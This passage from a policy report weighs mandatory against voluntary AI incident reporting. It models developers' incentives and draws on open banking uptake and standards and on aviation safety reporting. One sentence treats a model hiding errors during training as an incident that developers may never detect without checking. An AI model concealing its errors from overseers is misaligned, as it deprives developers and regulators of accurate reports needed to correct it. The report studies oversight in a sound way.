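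Finally, a developer may disclose an incident because it fears that someone else will reveal it first. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a victim or a journalist exposes the incident, and that exposure would leave the developer 25 worse off than an admission. Silence then carries an expected loss of 7.5, which is more than the 6 the developer gains by it. This pressure is strongest when the harm occurs outside the company, as at Hugging Face, and almost absent for a fault in a training run that only employees could know about. Even when the pressure exists, it does not always lead companies to disclose the worst news. Guttman, Kremer and colleagues (2024) modelled a manager who knows that outside news, true or false, may also reveal the company's value. The manager always discloses good enough results, sometimes discloses middling ones, and never discloses those below a lower threshold.

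### When a mandate changes the decision

A legal penalty works in the same way as the fear of exposure. A developer that reports loses 6. One that stays silent risks a penalty F with probability d, the chance that the authorities detect the violation. A developer that cares only about these sums will report if:

d × F > 6

To make reporting the better choice, the penalty must exceed 12 if the chance of detection is 50%, 60 if it is 10%, and 600 if it is 1%. The required penalty also rises in proportion to the net cost of reporting. If the report would also bring 50 in damages, the developer's loss from reporting rises from 6 to 56, and at a 10% chance of detection the penalty must exceed 560. Protection from liability and a larger fine are therefore substitutes to some extent.

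If the law punishes only companies that knew about an incident and hid it, the authorities must both discover the incident and prove that the company knew. If the chance of discovery is 20% and the chance of then proving knowledge is 50%, the chance of a penalty is 10%. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, a small sum for a large frontier developer.

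Real companies probably comply more than the inequality suggests. Many employees won't break a law even when doing so would benefit the company, and some would report a company that did. If an unreported incident later becomes public, it also does the company more damage when the law required a report. Still, if nobody checks compliance, a mandatory scheme relies on much the same goodwill as a voluntary one.

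A mandate can also discourage companies from testing their products for risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled companies that can pay to learn how risky their products are. A company that may withhold a bad result has more reason to test than one that must publish it. Suppose a test costs 3 and good and bad results are equally likely. Publishing a good result raises profit by 10, and publishing a bad one lowers it by 10. Under a mandate, the average gain from testing is zero before subtracting the cost of the test, so the company doesn't test. Customers don't take its silence as a sign of a bad result, because they know it would have had to publish any result.

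If disclosure is instead voluntary, and suspicion costs every silent company 2, a company that tests gains 10 half the time and loses 2 the other half, an average gain of 4. A company that doesn't test loses 2, so testing is worth 6, twice its cost. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a mandate reduces testing but doesn't necessarily end it, and either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that requiring AI developers to disclose safety results may deter some from testing rigorously.

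The objection is more serious for AI failures that a developer is unlikely to discover without checking. A developer will often hear about an incident that harms outsiders even if it wasn't looking, because the victims complain. But it may never learn that a model hid errors during training unless it spends money on checking. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much companies test, but regulators seldom know enough to do that. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

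The choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure matters less in their model if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless. Customers can then ignore the risk because they know the company will compensate them. This result assumes that the company can afford to pay and that the people harmed are its customers, and a serious AI incident could violate both assumptions.

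## Open banking uptake with and without a mandate

Economic theory gives reasons to expect both silence and disclosure from companies that can choose whether to report, and AI reporting laws are too new to show which prediction is right. Open banking has a longer record. In 2017 the UK ordered its largest banks to share customer data. By 2024, 95 jurisdictions had some form of open banking, and only some of them compelled banks to take part.

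### How the regimes differ

Eroglu, Cornelli and colleagues (2026), in *Opening doors to open finance*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, sort the regimes into three groups:

- Prescriptive: authorities require banks to share data when a customer consents, often through one technical standard, and make the firms that receive the data register with a supervisor.
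- Facilitative: authorities publish guidelines and recommended practices but leave the decision to the banks.
- Market-led: no rule requires or forbids sharing, and firms arrange it through private contracts.

This grouping runs together whether a bank must join and whether a bank that joins must follow a set standard. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The Global State of Open Banking and Open Finance* (2024) separates them, which gives five types:

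| Type | Must banks share? | Must they follow a set standard? | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated and standardised | Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Mandated | Yes | No | 9 |
| Standardised | No | Yes, if they share | 5 |
| Guided implementation | No | No, though authorities may publish one | 12 |
| Voluntary | No | No | 16 |

Colombia has the "standardised" type. Banks there may stay out, but those that join must follow an official standard. An AI equivalent would be a reporting scheme that developers need not join, but in which all members must fill in the same form.

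The Cambridge researchers call the top three types regulation-led, which gives 54 regulation-led jurisdictions and 28 market-driven ones. But 27 of the 54 are European Union members, which follow a single directive. If the EU is counted once, there are 28 of each.

Sources also disagree about some of the labels in the table. The Cambridge researchers put the United States in the regulation-led group because of a pending federal rule, while Eroglu and colleagues think "market-led" describes the country better in practice. The Cambridge researchers classify New Zealand's early scheme as voluntary, and the BIS paper classifies it as facilitative.

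### Who had to share, and who could choose

The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, ordered the nine largest banking groups, including Barclays, HSBC and Lloyds, to let customers share account data with authorised firms and make payments through them. The groups also had to set up and fund a body to write and maintain a common standard. Smaller banks only had to meet the EU rules that applied in Britain at the time.

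The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) required every bank that offered payment accounts, whatever its size, to let licensed firms read account data and start payments with the customer's consent. It did not specifically require banks to use APIs.

Australia went further than either in scope, because its Consumer Data Right was meant to cover the whole economy. The four largest banks had to start sharing data in July 2020 and other banks a year later. The government later added energy retailers, and the staged rollout to non-bank lenders was due to begin in November 2026. A government body sets the standard, and generally only accredited firms can receive data directly.

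In Brazil the duties apply to banks and to other financial firms, including those that receive bank data. This is similar to Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity rule for AI developers.

Korea is the hardest case to classify. The Cambridge researchers list it as regulation-led, and the BIS paper groups it with countries that adopted frameworks similar to the early mandates. But *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024), a study of government policies in 168 countries, found that East Asian countries tended to let banks decide whether to participate while specifying the technology in detail. The classification matters because Korea has the highest reported uptake, and it's not clear how much of that uptake resulted from requiring banks to participate.

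Singapore's monetary authority published a voluntary playbook in 2016 with principles for governance, data standards and consent. It also supported SGFinDex, a service that lets people gather their financial data from several institutions. Hong Kong's authority set out phases for data sharing, starting with information about bank products and moving on to customer data, and made its expectations plain without requiring participation. Both places relied on market forces because their banks already competed, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The APAC State of Open Banking and Open Finance*. A voluntary scheme that did well there might do worse where a few banks dominate.

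In the United States, data sharing grew through contracts between banks and financial technology companies (fintechs), often with a data aggregator as intermediary. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, but it could not bind banks without a detailed rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised one in late 2024 and reopened it for revision in 2025. When the BIS paper came out in March 2026, the US was still between a market-led and a prescriptive regime.

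### Uptake in six countries

The Korean and American figures below, and the API call figures for Brazil and Australia, come from Eroglu and colleagues. Brazil's consent data come from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Data sharing as the way forward*. The UK figures are from Open Banking Limited, which maintains the British standard. The Australian user count is from the country's competition regulator, as reported in Retail Banker International's *Australia adds non-bank lenders to CDR framework*. The New Zealand figure is from *Uptake of Consumer Data Right*, a web page by the country's business ministry, MBIE.

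| Country | Regime | Latest figures | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Disputed | 36 million (December 2023) | Subscribers |
| | | 194 million (December 2023) | Registered accounts |
| | | 20 a month (December 2023) | API calls per person |
| Brazil | Prescriptive | 55 a month (March 2025) | API calls per user |
| | | More than 42 million (2024) | Consents |
| United Kingdom | Prescriptive | 18.81 million (June 2026) | Connections between a user and a bank brand |
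| | | 2.92 billion (September 2026) | Successful API calls in the month |
| Australia | Prescriptive | About 13 (December 2025) | Banking API calls per resident in the month |
| | | More than 1.3 million (2026) | Users, including energy |
| United States | Market-led | 94 million (2024) | Accounts |
| New Zealand | Prescriptive since December 2025 | More than 27.5 million (October 2026) | Data requests in the month |

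Ranking the countries from this table would be a mistake. Korea's 36 million subscribers equal nearly 70% of its population, but someone who signs up through two institutions probably counts twice. The UK has the same problem. Joachim's *Open banking in 2025* explains that Open Banking Limited counts connections separately for each bank brand and can't tell when two belong to the same person. Even so, an Open Banking Limited press release described 15.16 million connections in July 2025 as nearly one in three British adults. Cambridge Judge Business School put use at 13% of the population and 18% of businesses.

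API calls avoid double counting, but they measure software activity. An app that automatically refreshes a bank balance makes calls even when nobody opens it. In June 2026, the UK's API calls rose by 4.4% while its user connections fell by 4.2%.

Whether calls are divided by residents or by users matters even more. The UK recorded 2.81 billion calls that month, which is about 41 for each of its roughly 69 million residents, or 149 for each user connection. Australia's 374 million banking calls in December 2025 come to 13 per resident. They come to 288 per user if all of the 1.3 million people in the 2026 count had already joined, and more if some had not. Eroglu and colleagues describe Brazil's 55 calls as both "per capita" and "per user". Brazil is ahead of the UK and Australia if the figure is per resident, but behind both if it is per user.

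The BIS paper has uptake data for only seven members of the G20 group of large economies: the five in the table other than New Zealand, plus India and Türkiye. The United States is the only clearly market-led country among them. The data don't include Singapore or Hong Kong, the standard examples of a facilitative regime.

### A strong mandate with few users, and many users without one

Compulsion alone did not lead to wide use of Australia's open banking scheme. The consultancy Accenture reviewed the scheme for the Australian banks' association four years after its launch. Its *Consumer Data Right Strategic Review* (2024) found that 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. Customers revoked or let lapse 51% of the arrangements that existed at some point that year.

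The 0.31% figure is slightly misleading. Accenture estimated that there were 174,000 active customers, which implies a base of about 56 million, twice the population of Australia. The base must include businesses and count people once for each bank they use. As a share of residents, uptake would be about 0.6%, which is still very low. Accenture also estimated that the banks had spent about A$1.5 billion on the scheme since 2018, or about A$8,600 per active customer.

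The banks had an interest in making the scheme look expensive and unpopular, but the government's account is similar. The Australian Treasury's *Pro-competition market enabling infrastructure* (2025) called uptake slow, reported 226,000 users in the six months to June 2024, and cited an independent review that found costs had far exceeded the official estimates.

The Treasury gives two reasons. First, banks that doubt the scheme's success is in their interest may aim only to keep their costs down, which can leave outsiders with poor data, awkward procedures and little help when something breaks. Second, the scheme had offered customers little that they wanted. About half of consumer uptake in the UK and elsewhere is for making payments, but Australians could already do something similar through another system.

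In August 2024 the government announced a "reset" to simplify consent, cut compliance costs and focus on a few valuable uses. By 2026 the number of users had passed 1.3 million, up about 135% in a year, though still under 5% of the population. The major banks had been required to share data since 2020, so the requirement alone can't explain the surge. The reset may have helped, or developers may have needed time to build better products.

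The United States had no binding rule, yet by 2024 data sharing through a standard set by an industry body, the Financial Data Exchange, had reached 94 million accounts, or about 28 per 100 residents. The UK has about 27 user connections per 100 residents after more than eight years under a mandate. Accounts and connections are different measures, and the figures are two years apart, but the American scheme clearly did not fail for lack of a mandate.

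The United States isn't a clear example of voluntary sharing, though. Section 1033 had been law since 2010, so a bank that signed a contract in 2020 may have expected that a rule would eventually require it to share data. Banks also couldn't keep the data to themselves by refusing, because fintechs could ask customers for their passwords, log in as them and copy what was on the screen, a practice called screen scraping. Offering an API gave a bank some control over sharing that would have happened anyway. AI developers face similar pressure only when a victim or a journalist could reveal an incident first.

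### What a mandate secures

An open banking mandate binds banks, but no country requires customers to take part. They still have to find a service worth using, agree to share their data and keep agreeing. By March 2025, Australia had 101 banks and energy retailers sharing data but still had few users. Providers that join also don't necessarily launch a product. In August 2026, the UK had 326 regulated providers, according to Open Banking Limited, and 140 regulated firms with a live service for customers.

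Usage is therefore weak evidence of how many banks take part, with or without a mandate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that private contracts often fail to produce universal supply. Banks and fintechs may not agree on terms, and fintechs may deal only with the largest banks, which leaves customers of small banks unable to use their services. Even with a total of 94 million accounts, many people could be in that position. Regulation-led regimes also seem to get started about 22% faster, by the Centre's estimate.

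In AI incident reporting, a developer filing reports is most like a bank participating in open banking, and an agency or another developer learning from those reports is most like a customer using it. A law can make developers file, but Australia's experience suggests that companies that take part only because they must may do the minimum. However, the worst gap in a voluntary AI scheme might be a single developer that stays out, and a mandate would address that gap.

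### New Zealand before and after

Comparing one country before and after it switches between voluntary and mandatory open banking should be more informative than comparing different countries, because its banks, customers and payment habits stay much the same. New Zealand began with an industry-led scheme, but since 1 December 2025 its largest banks have had to let customers share data with accredited providers (MBIE, *Regulated open banking gains momentum*, 2026). Those banks handled more than 27.5 million data requests in October 2026, about five per resident and 17.4% more than in September.

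The official series has no data from before the mandate. Full reporting started in May 2026, five months after the duty took effect, and is meant to cover only accredited firms using the regulated APIs. If a budgeting app moved its existing customers from the old industry scheme to the new channel, their requests would look like growth even though nobody new had started sharing data. Use of the regulated APIs is rising quickly under the mandate, but showing that the mandate caused the rise would require counts from the industry scheme for the months before December 2025, and preferably data from a similar country that didn't switch to a mandate.

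### Investment and lending after a policy

Babina and colleagues get closer to cause and effect. They asked whether open banking policies lead investors to put more money into fintech start-ups, using venture capital deals from 2011 to 2021 in 21 countries with good data. Countries adopted their policies in different years, so the researchers could compare a country that had just adopted one with others in its region that hadn't yet. In simplified form, they estimated:

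log(1 + fintech investment) = β × policy adopted + γ × other venture investment + country effect + region-and-year effect

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as the size of the American venture capital industry. The region-and-year effect removes booms and slumps that hit a whole region at once, and the term for other venture investment removes general enthusiasm for start-ups in one country. β measures the remaining change that followed the policy.

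β was 0.31 for the number of deals and 0.87 for the money invested. These are in logarithms, so they correspond to increases of about 36% (e^0.31 ≈ 1.36) and 139% (e^0.87 ≈ 2.39). A typical country and year had 19 fintech deals worth $89 million, so the increases amount to about seven more deals and $125 million more investment. Fintech investment was not already rising faster in countries about to adopt a policy than in other countries. The effect disappeared when the researchers dated each policy five years too early or looked at start-ups outside fintech.

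This is good evidence that open banking policies attract investors, but much weaker evidence about mandates. The study covers any government policy to promote open banking, and of the policies far enough along to classify, 88% compelled banks to share data, leaving few voluntary ones for comparison. Babina and colleagues did find signs that compulsion drives the result, but they call this finding tentative because the sample is so small. Ten of the 21 countries are EU members under the same directive, PSD2, and the researchers weight the countries it covers as one observation, which leaves about a dozen independent cases at most. Three of the 21 (Canada, China and the United States) had not adopted a policy. Investment also jumped soon after a policy passed, often before banks had to share anything, so it reflects what investors expected customers to do.

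A second test in the same study is more directly about compulsory sharing. From 2017, a separate British rule required the nine largest banks to share data about small businesses with other lenders if the business agreed. Credit histories were already available, and the new information was mainly about cash flow, which only the business's own bank had held until then. The rule covered only businesses with annual turnover below £25 million, so Babina and colleagues could compare firms above and below that threshold, before and after the rule took effect.

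The rule raised a firm's chance of borrowing from a new lender in a given year by 1.36 percentage points, or about a quarter, from an average of 5.3%. The whole effect came from firms that had borrowed from one of the nine banks, and customers of lenders with no duty to share saw almost no change. Most of the new lending relationships were with non-banks. Firms that had never borrowed before didn't gain.

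In this case, the legal duty seems to have led banks to share data, since they had kept valuable information to themselves until the rule required them to release it. But the test compares mandatory sharing with almost no sharing, so it can't show whether guidelines like Singapore's, or a well-designed agreement among the banks, would have achieved as much.

Eroglu and colleagues are similarly cautious. They write that mandatory participation has generally helped to loosen established firms' hold on data, but that there is "no evidence to suggest that it is a necessary condition" for a level playing field. They are discussing competition between banks and newcomers, not the number of users. They also report only a lack of evidence, and figures for seven countries, only one of them clearly market-led, could hardly have shown that a mandate was necessary. Accenture did count Singapore among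 the successful regimes, alongside Brazil and India, and credited all three with good supporting infrastructure and services whose value customers could see. To test whether Singapore did as well as Britain without a mandate, researchers would need uptake figures for both countries in the same units.

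## Common standards and trust in open banking

Britain and the EU both required banks to share customers' data, but only Britain also required its largest banks to use a common technical standard. Comparing the two gives some idea of what a common standard adds to mandatory participation. Use of the resulting services also depends on trust, because customers have to be willing to share their data, and banks and fintechs have to deal with possible rivals.

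### One specification or many

Britain's common standard covers API specifications, data formats and security rules. The nine largest banks also had to fund a central directory of participating firms. A trustee tried to get the banks to agree and could decide for them when they did not, according to *The (unmet) potential of Open Banking* (2023), a report by the economics consultancy Oxera.

The EU directive PSD2 required banks to give licensed firms access without a contract and without charge. Colangelo (2024), in *Open Banking Goes to Washington*, explains that the directive prescribed no single interface because policymakers wanted to encourage competition and innovation. A bank could build a dedicated API or give firms access through the interface its own customers used. A bank that built an API also had to offer a fallback in case the API failed.

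To connect to the large British banks, a budgeting app has to:

1. get authorisation from the financial regulator
2. enrol in the central directory, where banks can check who it is
3. write software to the common specification and test it
4. ask each customer for consent and send them to their bank to confirm their identity
5. request the data through the bank's API

The first two steps happen once, and the software needs little change from one bank to the next. In the EU the app also needs a licence, which one country grants and the others recognise. But then, for each bank, it has to:

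1. find out which specification the bank follows and which optional parts it has adopted
2. write or adapt software for that version
3. guide customers through that bank's own consent and login screens
4. work out which data the bank leaves out
5. keep up with changes, and often maintain a second connection for when the API fails

Suppose 100 apps need to connect to 50 banks. If every bank's interface is different, the apps' developers have to build 100 × 50 = 5,000 connections. With a common standard, each app and each bank needs only one implementation, for a total of 150. The real difference is smaller, because many European banks follow similar specifications and even standardised connections need some testing.

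Companies called aggregators sell a way around the problem. An aggregator connects to all 50 banks and charges the apps for access through a single API, which brings the total back to about 150. TrueLayer, itself a fintech that connects to banks, argues in *PSD2* that aggregation is a competitive business that works well, and that Europe should build on its existing standards. Colangelo is more worried that a few large aggregators could come to dominate the market, since each additional bank and app makes an aggregator more useful.

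### What the differences cost

Third-party firms in the EU spent an estimated €35 million on problems with access to APIs and €140 million on maintaining older systems because the APIs did not work properly. Colangelo takes these figures from a study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS (2023) and the consultancy VVA. The same study estimated that banks spent a one-off €2.2 billion building the APIs, so the third-party firms' costs were only about 8% of that. But the estimates leave out services that firms never launched because connecting was too much trouble, and these could matter more.

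UK Finance, a trade body for banks, estimated that setting up the infrastructure for Britain's open banking standard cost £1.5 billion between 2016 and 2019. Oxera works this out at about £214 for each of the 7 million users in 2023, but warns that the total may include money banks would have spent anyway to comply with PSD2. A common standard clearly saves third-party firms work, but there is no good evidence that it saves banks money.

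Customers' apps also receive different data from different European banks. *Open Banking Standards Fragmentation* (2026), a guide from a company that compares open banking providers, reports an analysis of live traffic at 4,491 institutions. ING in the Netherlands identified the recipient's account in only 36% of personal debit transactions. Handelsbanken in Sweden supplied one piece of information for 83% of personal accounts and for no business accounts. The Berlin Group, an industry standards body, says about 80% of PSD2 APIs follow its specification, but the specification leaves many fields optional.

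Consent procedures varied just as much. Some banks' procedures took one to three screens and 10 to 30 seconds, while others took five to 15 screens and two to three minutes. The guide treats all of them as compliant with PSD2 and attributes the differences to the lack of a single standard. But the European Banking Authority (EBA) had already identified several of the banks' practices as illegal obstacles in June 2020, and in 2021 it told national supervisors to have them removed. Part of Europe's problem was therefore weak enforcement, which a common standard would not have fixed.

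Banks can also apply a shared standard differently, as they did in France. France FinTech's *API performance* (2024) summarises a study of banks' APIs commissioned by four French payment firms. The study found that only 44% of the payments started by third-party firms were accepted, and that banks differed widely in how they used the status codes that indicate what has happened to a payment. The four firms had an interest in finding fault, and no British figure has been calculated in the same way. Britain did at least require its nine banks to pass a conformance test before they went live.

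The EBA recommended a single European standard, but the Commission did not propose one, according to Financier Worldwide's *Open banking and open finance*. Banks had already spent heavily on their APIs, and the Commission thought the cost of replacing them would outweigh the benefits. The rules that will replace PSD2 instead set more specific requirements for the quality of banks' interfaces and require the EBA to write standards for performance, uptime and fallback arrangements, according to the lawyers Zammit and Savona. The new rules will probably apply from the first half of 2028, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026). By then the EU will have had compulsory access without a single standard for ten years.

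### Does a standard need a mandate?

The United States developed a common standard without ordering banks to use one. Banks, aggregators, fintechs, payment networks and consumer groups belong to the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), whose standard firms can use without paying royalties. Between 2019 and 2022, third parties' attempts to access data with a customer's permission roughly doubled. The share of attempts that used screen scraping fell by a third from 2019, according to official estimates that Colangelo cites. He takes this as evidence that the market was already solving the problem.

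When the US consumer finance regulator proposed its data-sharing rule in 2023, it left the technical details to bodies like FDX. It feared that a detailed federal standard would soon become obsolete or hold banks to 2023 technology for decades.

Before Türkiye regulated open banking, firms used their own incompatible methods, which Eroglu and colleagues describe as a serious barrier to connecting with one another. The country then adapted standards to local needs and built shared central infrastructure. In a system like this, one operator handles jobs such as checking firms' identities or passing data between them, which makes joining simpler but leaves every firm dependent on that operator. Eroglu and colleagues say the change reduced friction, but they give no costs or failure rates from before and after it.

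From cases like Türkiye and Britain, they conclude that "mandating well-defined technical standards is a prerequisite" for large-scale open finance. This is too strong, because a single case of large-scale open finance without a mandated standard would disprove it, and the 94 million American accounts using FDX's standard look like one. American banks may have expected a federal rule, but that expectation didn't amount to a mandated standard.

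The European evidence supports a weaker version of the claim that large-scale sharing needs common standards: without them, sharing costs more and works less well. There is little evidence that governments have to impose the standards. The best case for compulsion is a service that needs nearly every bank to take part. Oxera gives the example of a shop that wants to check customers' ages using their bank records. If only a few banks take part, the shop still needs another way to check everyone else, so it may not use the service at all.

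Eroglu and colleagues argue more strongly for mandatory standards than for mandatory participation. Colombia's scheme shows that a country can require standards without requiring participation.

### Customers' trust

Many people don't want to share their financial data even when they might gain from it. In a Brazilian survey by CGAP, a group that promotes access to finance, only 27% of respondents said they would share their data to get benefits such as better loan terms and higher credit limits. Eroglu and colleagues, who cite the survey, do not give its sample size.

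CGAP also surveyed about 2,000 smartphone users in India, where firms called account aggregators pass data between institutions with the customer's consent. Only 12% were familiar with account aggregators, while 20% were willing to share their financial data, so at least 8% were willing to share without being familiar with the scheme. Women, rural residents and people with less education were less aware of account aggregators and less willing to share their data. Among respondents who had applied for loans, 10% had used an account aggregator. The survey excluded people without smartphones, who may well be warier.

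Neither survey measures trust directly. Someone may refuse because they distrust the recipient, don't want a loan, or don't want to make the effort. Survey answers are also a poor guide to behavior. It would be hard to predict Brazil's tens of millions of consents from the 27% figure, for example.

No known study isolates the effect of a mandate on trust. The Brazilian and Indian surveys have no comparison group under a voluntary regime, and Eroglu and colleagues leave the effect of different regimes on consumer trust to future research. A good study would ask the same questions of customers before and after a mandate, and of customers in a similar country without one. Even then, it would be hard to separate the mandate's effect from that of the licensing and consent rules that usually come with it.

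The nearest evidence is research, cited by Eroglu and colleagues, which found that people became more confident about sharing data with fintechs as they gained more control over it. A voluntary scheme could give customers that control too.

### Trust between banks and third-party firms

Banks also have reason to be wary, because customers may blame them if a third-party firm leaks data or helps a fraudster. Screen scraping increased this risk, because a firm with a customer's password could see everything in the account, not just the data it needed. Licensed firms can also pass data on to other companies, such as lenders. Oxera noted in 2023 that the British standard had a place to name these companies, but no rule required firms to fill it in.

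Third-party firms have the opposite worry, since they depend on access that a competitor controls. A bank can obey a sharing rule and still make the process slow or confusing enough that customers give up. In a recent survey of fintechs that Eroglu and colleagues cite, 29% found open banking and open finance frameworks effective and 24% found them ineffective. Another 23% had no framework available but thought one would help. The survey asked about usefulness, but a firm that can't rely on banks to cooperate would have little reason to call a framework effective.

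Regulated schemes try to earn trust in three main ways: accreditation, consent rules and liability.

Accreditation is meant mainly to reassure banks and customers. A regulator checks firms before they can receive data, and a directory lets banks confirm that a firm has passed. A separate EU proposal would extend sharing to investments, pensions and other financial data, but would admit only regulated financial institutions and specially authorised information providers.

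Consent rules limit what firms can do with the data and for how long. Oxera reported that customers in Britain had to reconfirm long-term access every 90 days. According to the law firm Linklaters, the new EU rules will require a dashboard where customers can manage third parties' access, and will forbid banks from obstructing those firms in certain ways. The Commission explained in the review that appears in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2023)365* (2023) that the dashboard is meant to increase trust by letting customers see who has access and cancel it. Colangelo objects to a stricter American proposal to ban firms from using the data for targeted advertising, even without names attached, because customers might miss offers they would have liked.

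Liability determines who pays when something goes wrong and affects how carefully each side behaves. Oxera found that British banks and their customers bore most of the cost of fraud in open banking payments, while third-party firms bore none. Suppose an extra security screen prevents £100 of fraud a day but drives away customers whose purchases would have earned shops and payment firms £300. The bank saves £100 and loses nothing, so it adds the screen, although everyone together is £200 worse off. If the screen instead prevented £300 of fraud and cost £100 in lost business, the payment firm would oppose it because it would lose business and save nothing.

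Oxera therefore recommends that each party bear the risks it can best control, which would give third-party firms more reason to help prevent fraud. In 2023, British guidance recommended that these firms send banks information about the risk of each payment, but did not require it, so the exchange of warnings was partly voluntary even though the scheme made access compulsory.

### Minimum compliance and access fees

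Banks that must share data for free have little reason to do it well. Oxera argues that they can't justify spending more on better APIs when third-party firms pay them nothing, so they stop at the legal minimum. European banks told the Commission much the same. The argument suits banks, and Ulster Bank hosts Oxera's report on its developer website, but a former regulator describes the same problem.

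In PYMNTS's *Former UK Open Banking Head Urges US to Learn Its Playbook*, Bill Roberts, who used to run open banking at the UK's competition regulator, said that "probably the biggest mistake we made" was to let banks design their own process for confirming customers' identities. The regulator assumed they would make it smooth. But the process led customers to the banks' competitors, and banks filled it with extra clicks, security questions and warnings that made sharing sound dangerous. Roberts thinks about six months were lost before the regulator set standards.

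Roberts and Oxera agree about the incentive but favour different remedies. Roberts thinks regulators should use legal powers to fix a lack of competition, and can loosen the rules as third-party firms grow stronger. He accepts that the United States, where no bank is as dominant as Britain's largest, may need lighter regulation.

Oxera thinks the best remedy depends on the service. Regulators could extend the mandate, which would bring in every bank but give them no reason to improve. They could let banks charge for "premium" APIs that do more than the law requires, which would reward improvement but might leave gaps where some banks don't join. Or banks and third-party firms could set up a joint scheme with common rules and fees, as card networks do, provided it didn't break competition law. Oxera cites itsme, a digital identity app that uses data from banks and that 80% of Belgians use,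 as an example of what commercial arrangements can achieve. It concedes that a wider mandate may be best where a service needs every bank and commercial incentives matter less.

In 2025, JPMorgan introduced fees for third parties that access its customers' data. The US regulator's 2023 proposal would have banned such fees. According to Eroglu and colleagues, supporters see these charges as fair compensation for the cost of infrastructure and cyber security, while critics fear that protecting established banks could limit competition and innovation. Both can be right, since a fee can pay for a better API, but a bank that competes with the apps it charges also gains if the fee puts them out of business.

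The EU's planned reforms are meant to separate these effects. The Commission proposed to keep the basic service free and let banks charge for anything beyond it. Its other proposal covers a wider range of financial data, for which banks had not yet built anything, and would allow reasonable compensation from the start. Colangelo prefers this to the American proposal, which would have required high performance and banned any charge.

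The American proposal would have required banks to answer at least 99.5% of requests within 3.5 seconds. That kind of rule prevents slow or broken connections, but a bank could meet it and still leave out useful data or send customers through 15 consent screens. Regulators can write more detailed rules to deal with each new problem, as Britain did, but these are slow to change. Oxera expected one set of fairly minor updates to the British standard to take 14 or 15 months.

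## Safety reporting in other industries

Banks share data all day with the customer's consent, while AI incident reports are occasional and can harm the developers that file them. A budgeting app can also detect within seconds whether a bank has answered its request, whereas often only the developer knows that an AI incident has happened.

These differences limit what a regulator can enforce. It can require banks to answer 99.5% of requests because the apps that send the requests keep their own count. A rule that developers must report 99.5% of incidents would be nearly impossible to enforce, since only the developers would have a full count. Demand for incident reports is also weaker, because an app will complain if it gets no data, but people won't ask for a report on an incident they haven't heard of.

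Two lessons from open banking still apply: participation is different from use, and a common format helps. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents across 22 US federal agencies. These requirements, some of which are duplicates, make the data hard to combine.

AI may need its own reporting format. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. An agent may take many steps before anything goes wrong, so a form built around one input and one output could miss the cause. With advice from 23 experts, the researchers listed what a report should contain, including the agent's memory, the tools it used and how much autonomy it had.

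On whether companies will admit to failures, and what makes them do it, older safety industries are a better guide than banking.

### Aviation

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the US confidential reporting system to that crash.

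The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and can't fine anyone or take away a licence. The FAA had recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

Anyone can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), though most come from people who work in aviation. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and group it with any others about the same event. They may phone the person who filed it. They then remove everything that could identify that person, send back the part of the form with the name on it as proof of filing, and destroy the original report. If the report describes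 a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it.

The proof of filing is valuable because the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence for a violation if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have known about it

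The FAA can still record that a violation took place. Accidents are excluded, which leaves the worst events under ordinary law. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory power, investigates them.

NASA received about 400 reports a month when the system started and 8,841 a month in 2023. It has now received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The reports also contributed to changes in procedure, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical stages of a flight.

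None of these figures measures coverage, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. The count also varies with the amount of flying, and it fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Smaller declines can be impossible to interpret. For example, charter operators in a separate voluntary programme filed 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF, the safety foundation that collects these reports, suggests in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) that the season, safer flying and a drop in reporting may all have contributed.

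The most important difference from AI is that the aviation reports NASA collects "are from individuals and not business entities", as the agency noted in a paperwork filing. A pilot who reports a mistake protects his or her own licence and doesn't need the airline's agreement. An AI developer that reports an incident is a company describing its own product, and its lawyers will probably review the report before it is submitted.

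The European Union relies more on compulsory reporting in aviation. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report listed events that may pose a significant risk, normally within 72 hours. Their employers then have 72 hours to tell the authorities. Many of the listed events are near misses, such as two aircraft passing too close together. Employers and national authorities must also run voluntary channels for reporting anything not on the list. The regulation protects staff from punishment by their employers over what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct.

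### Medicine

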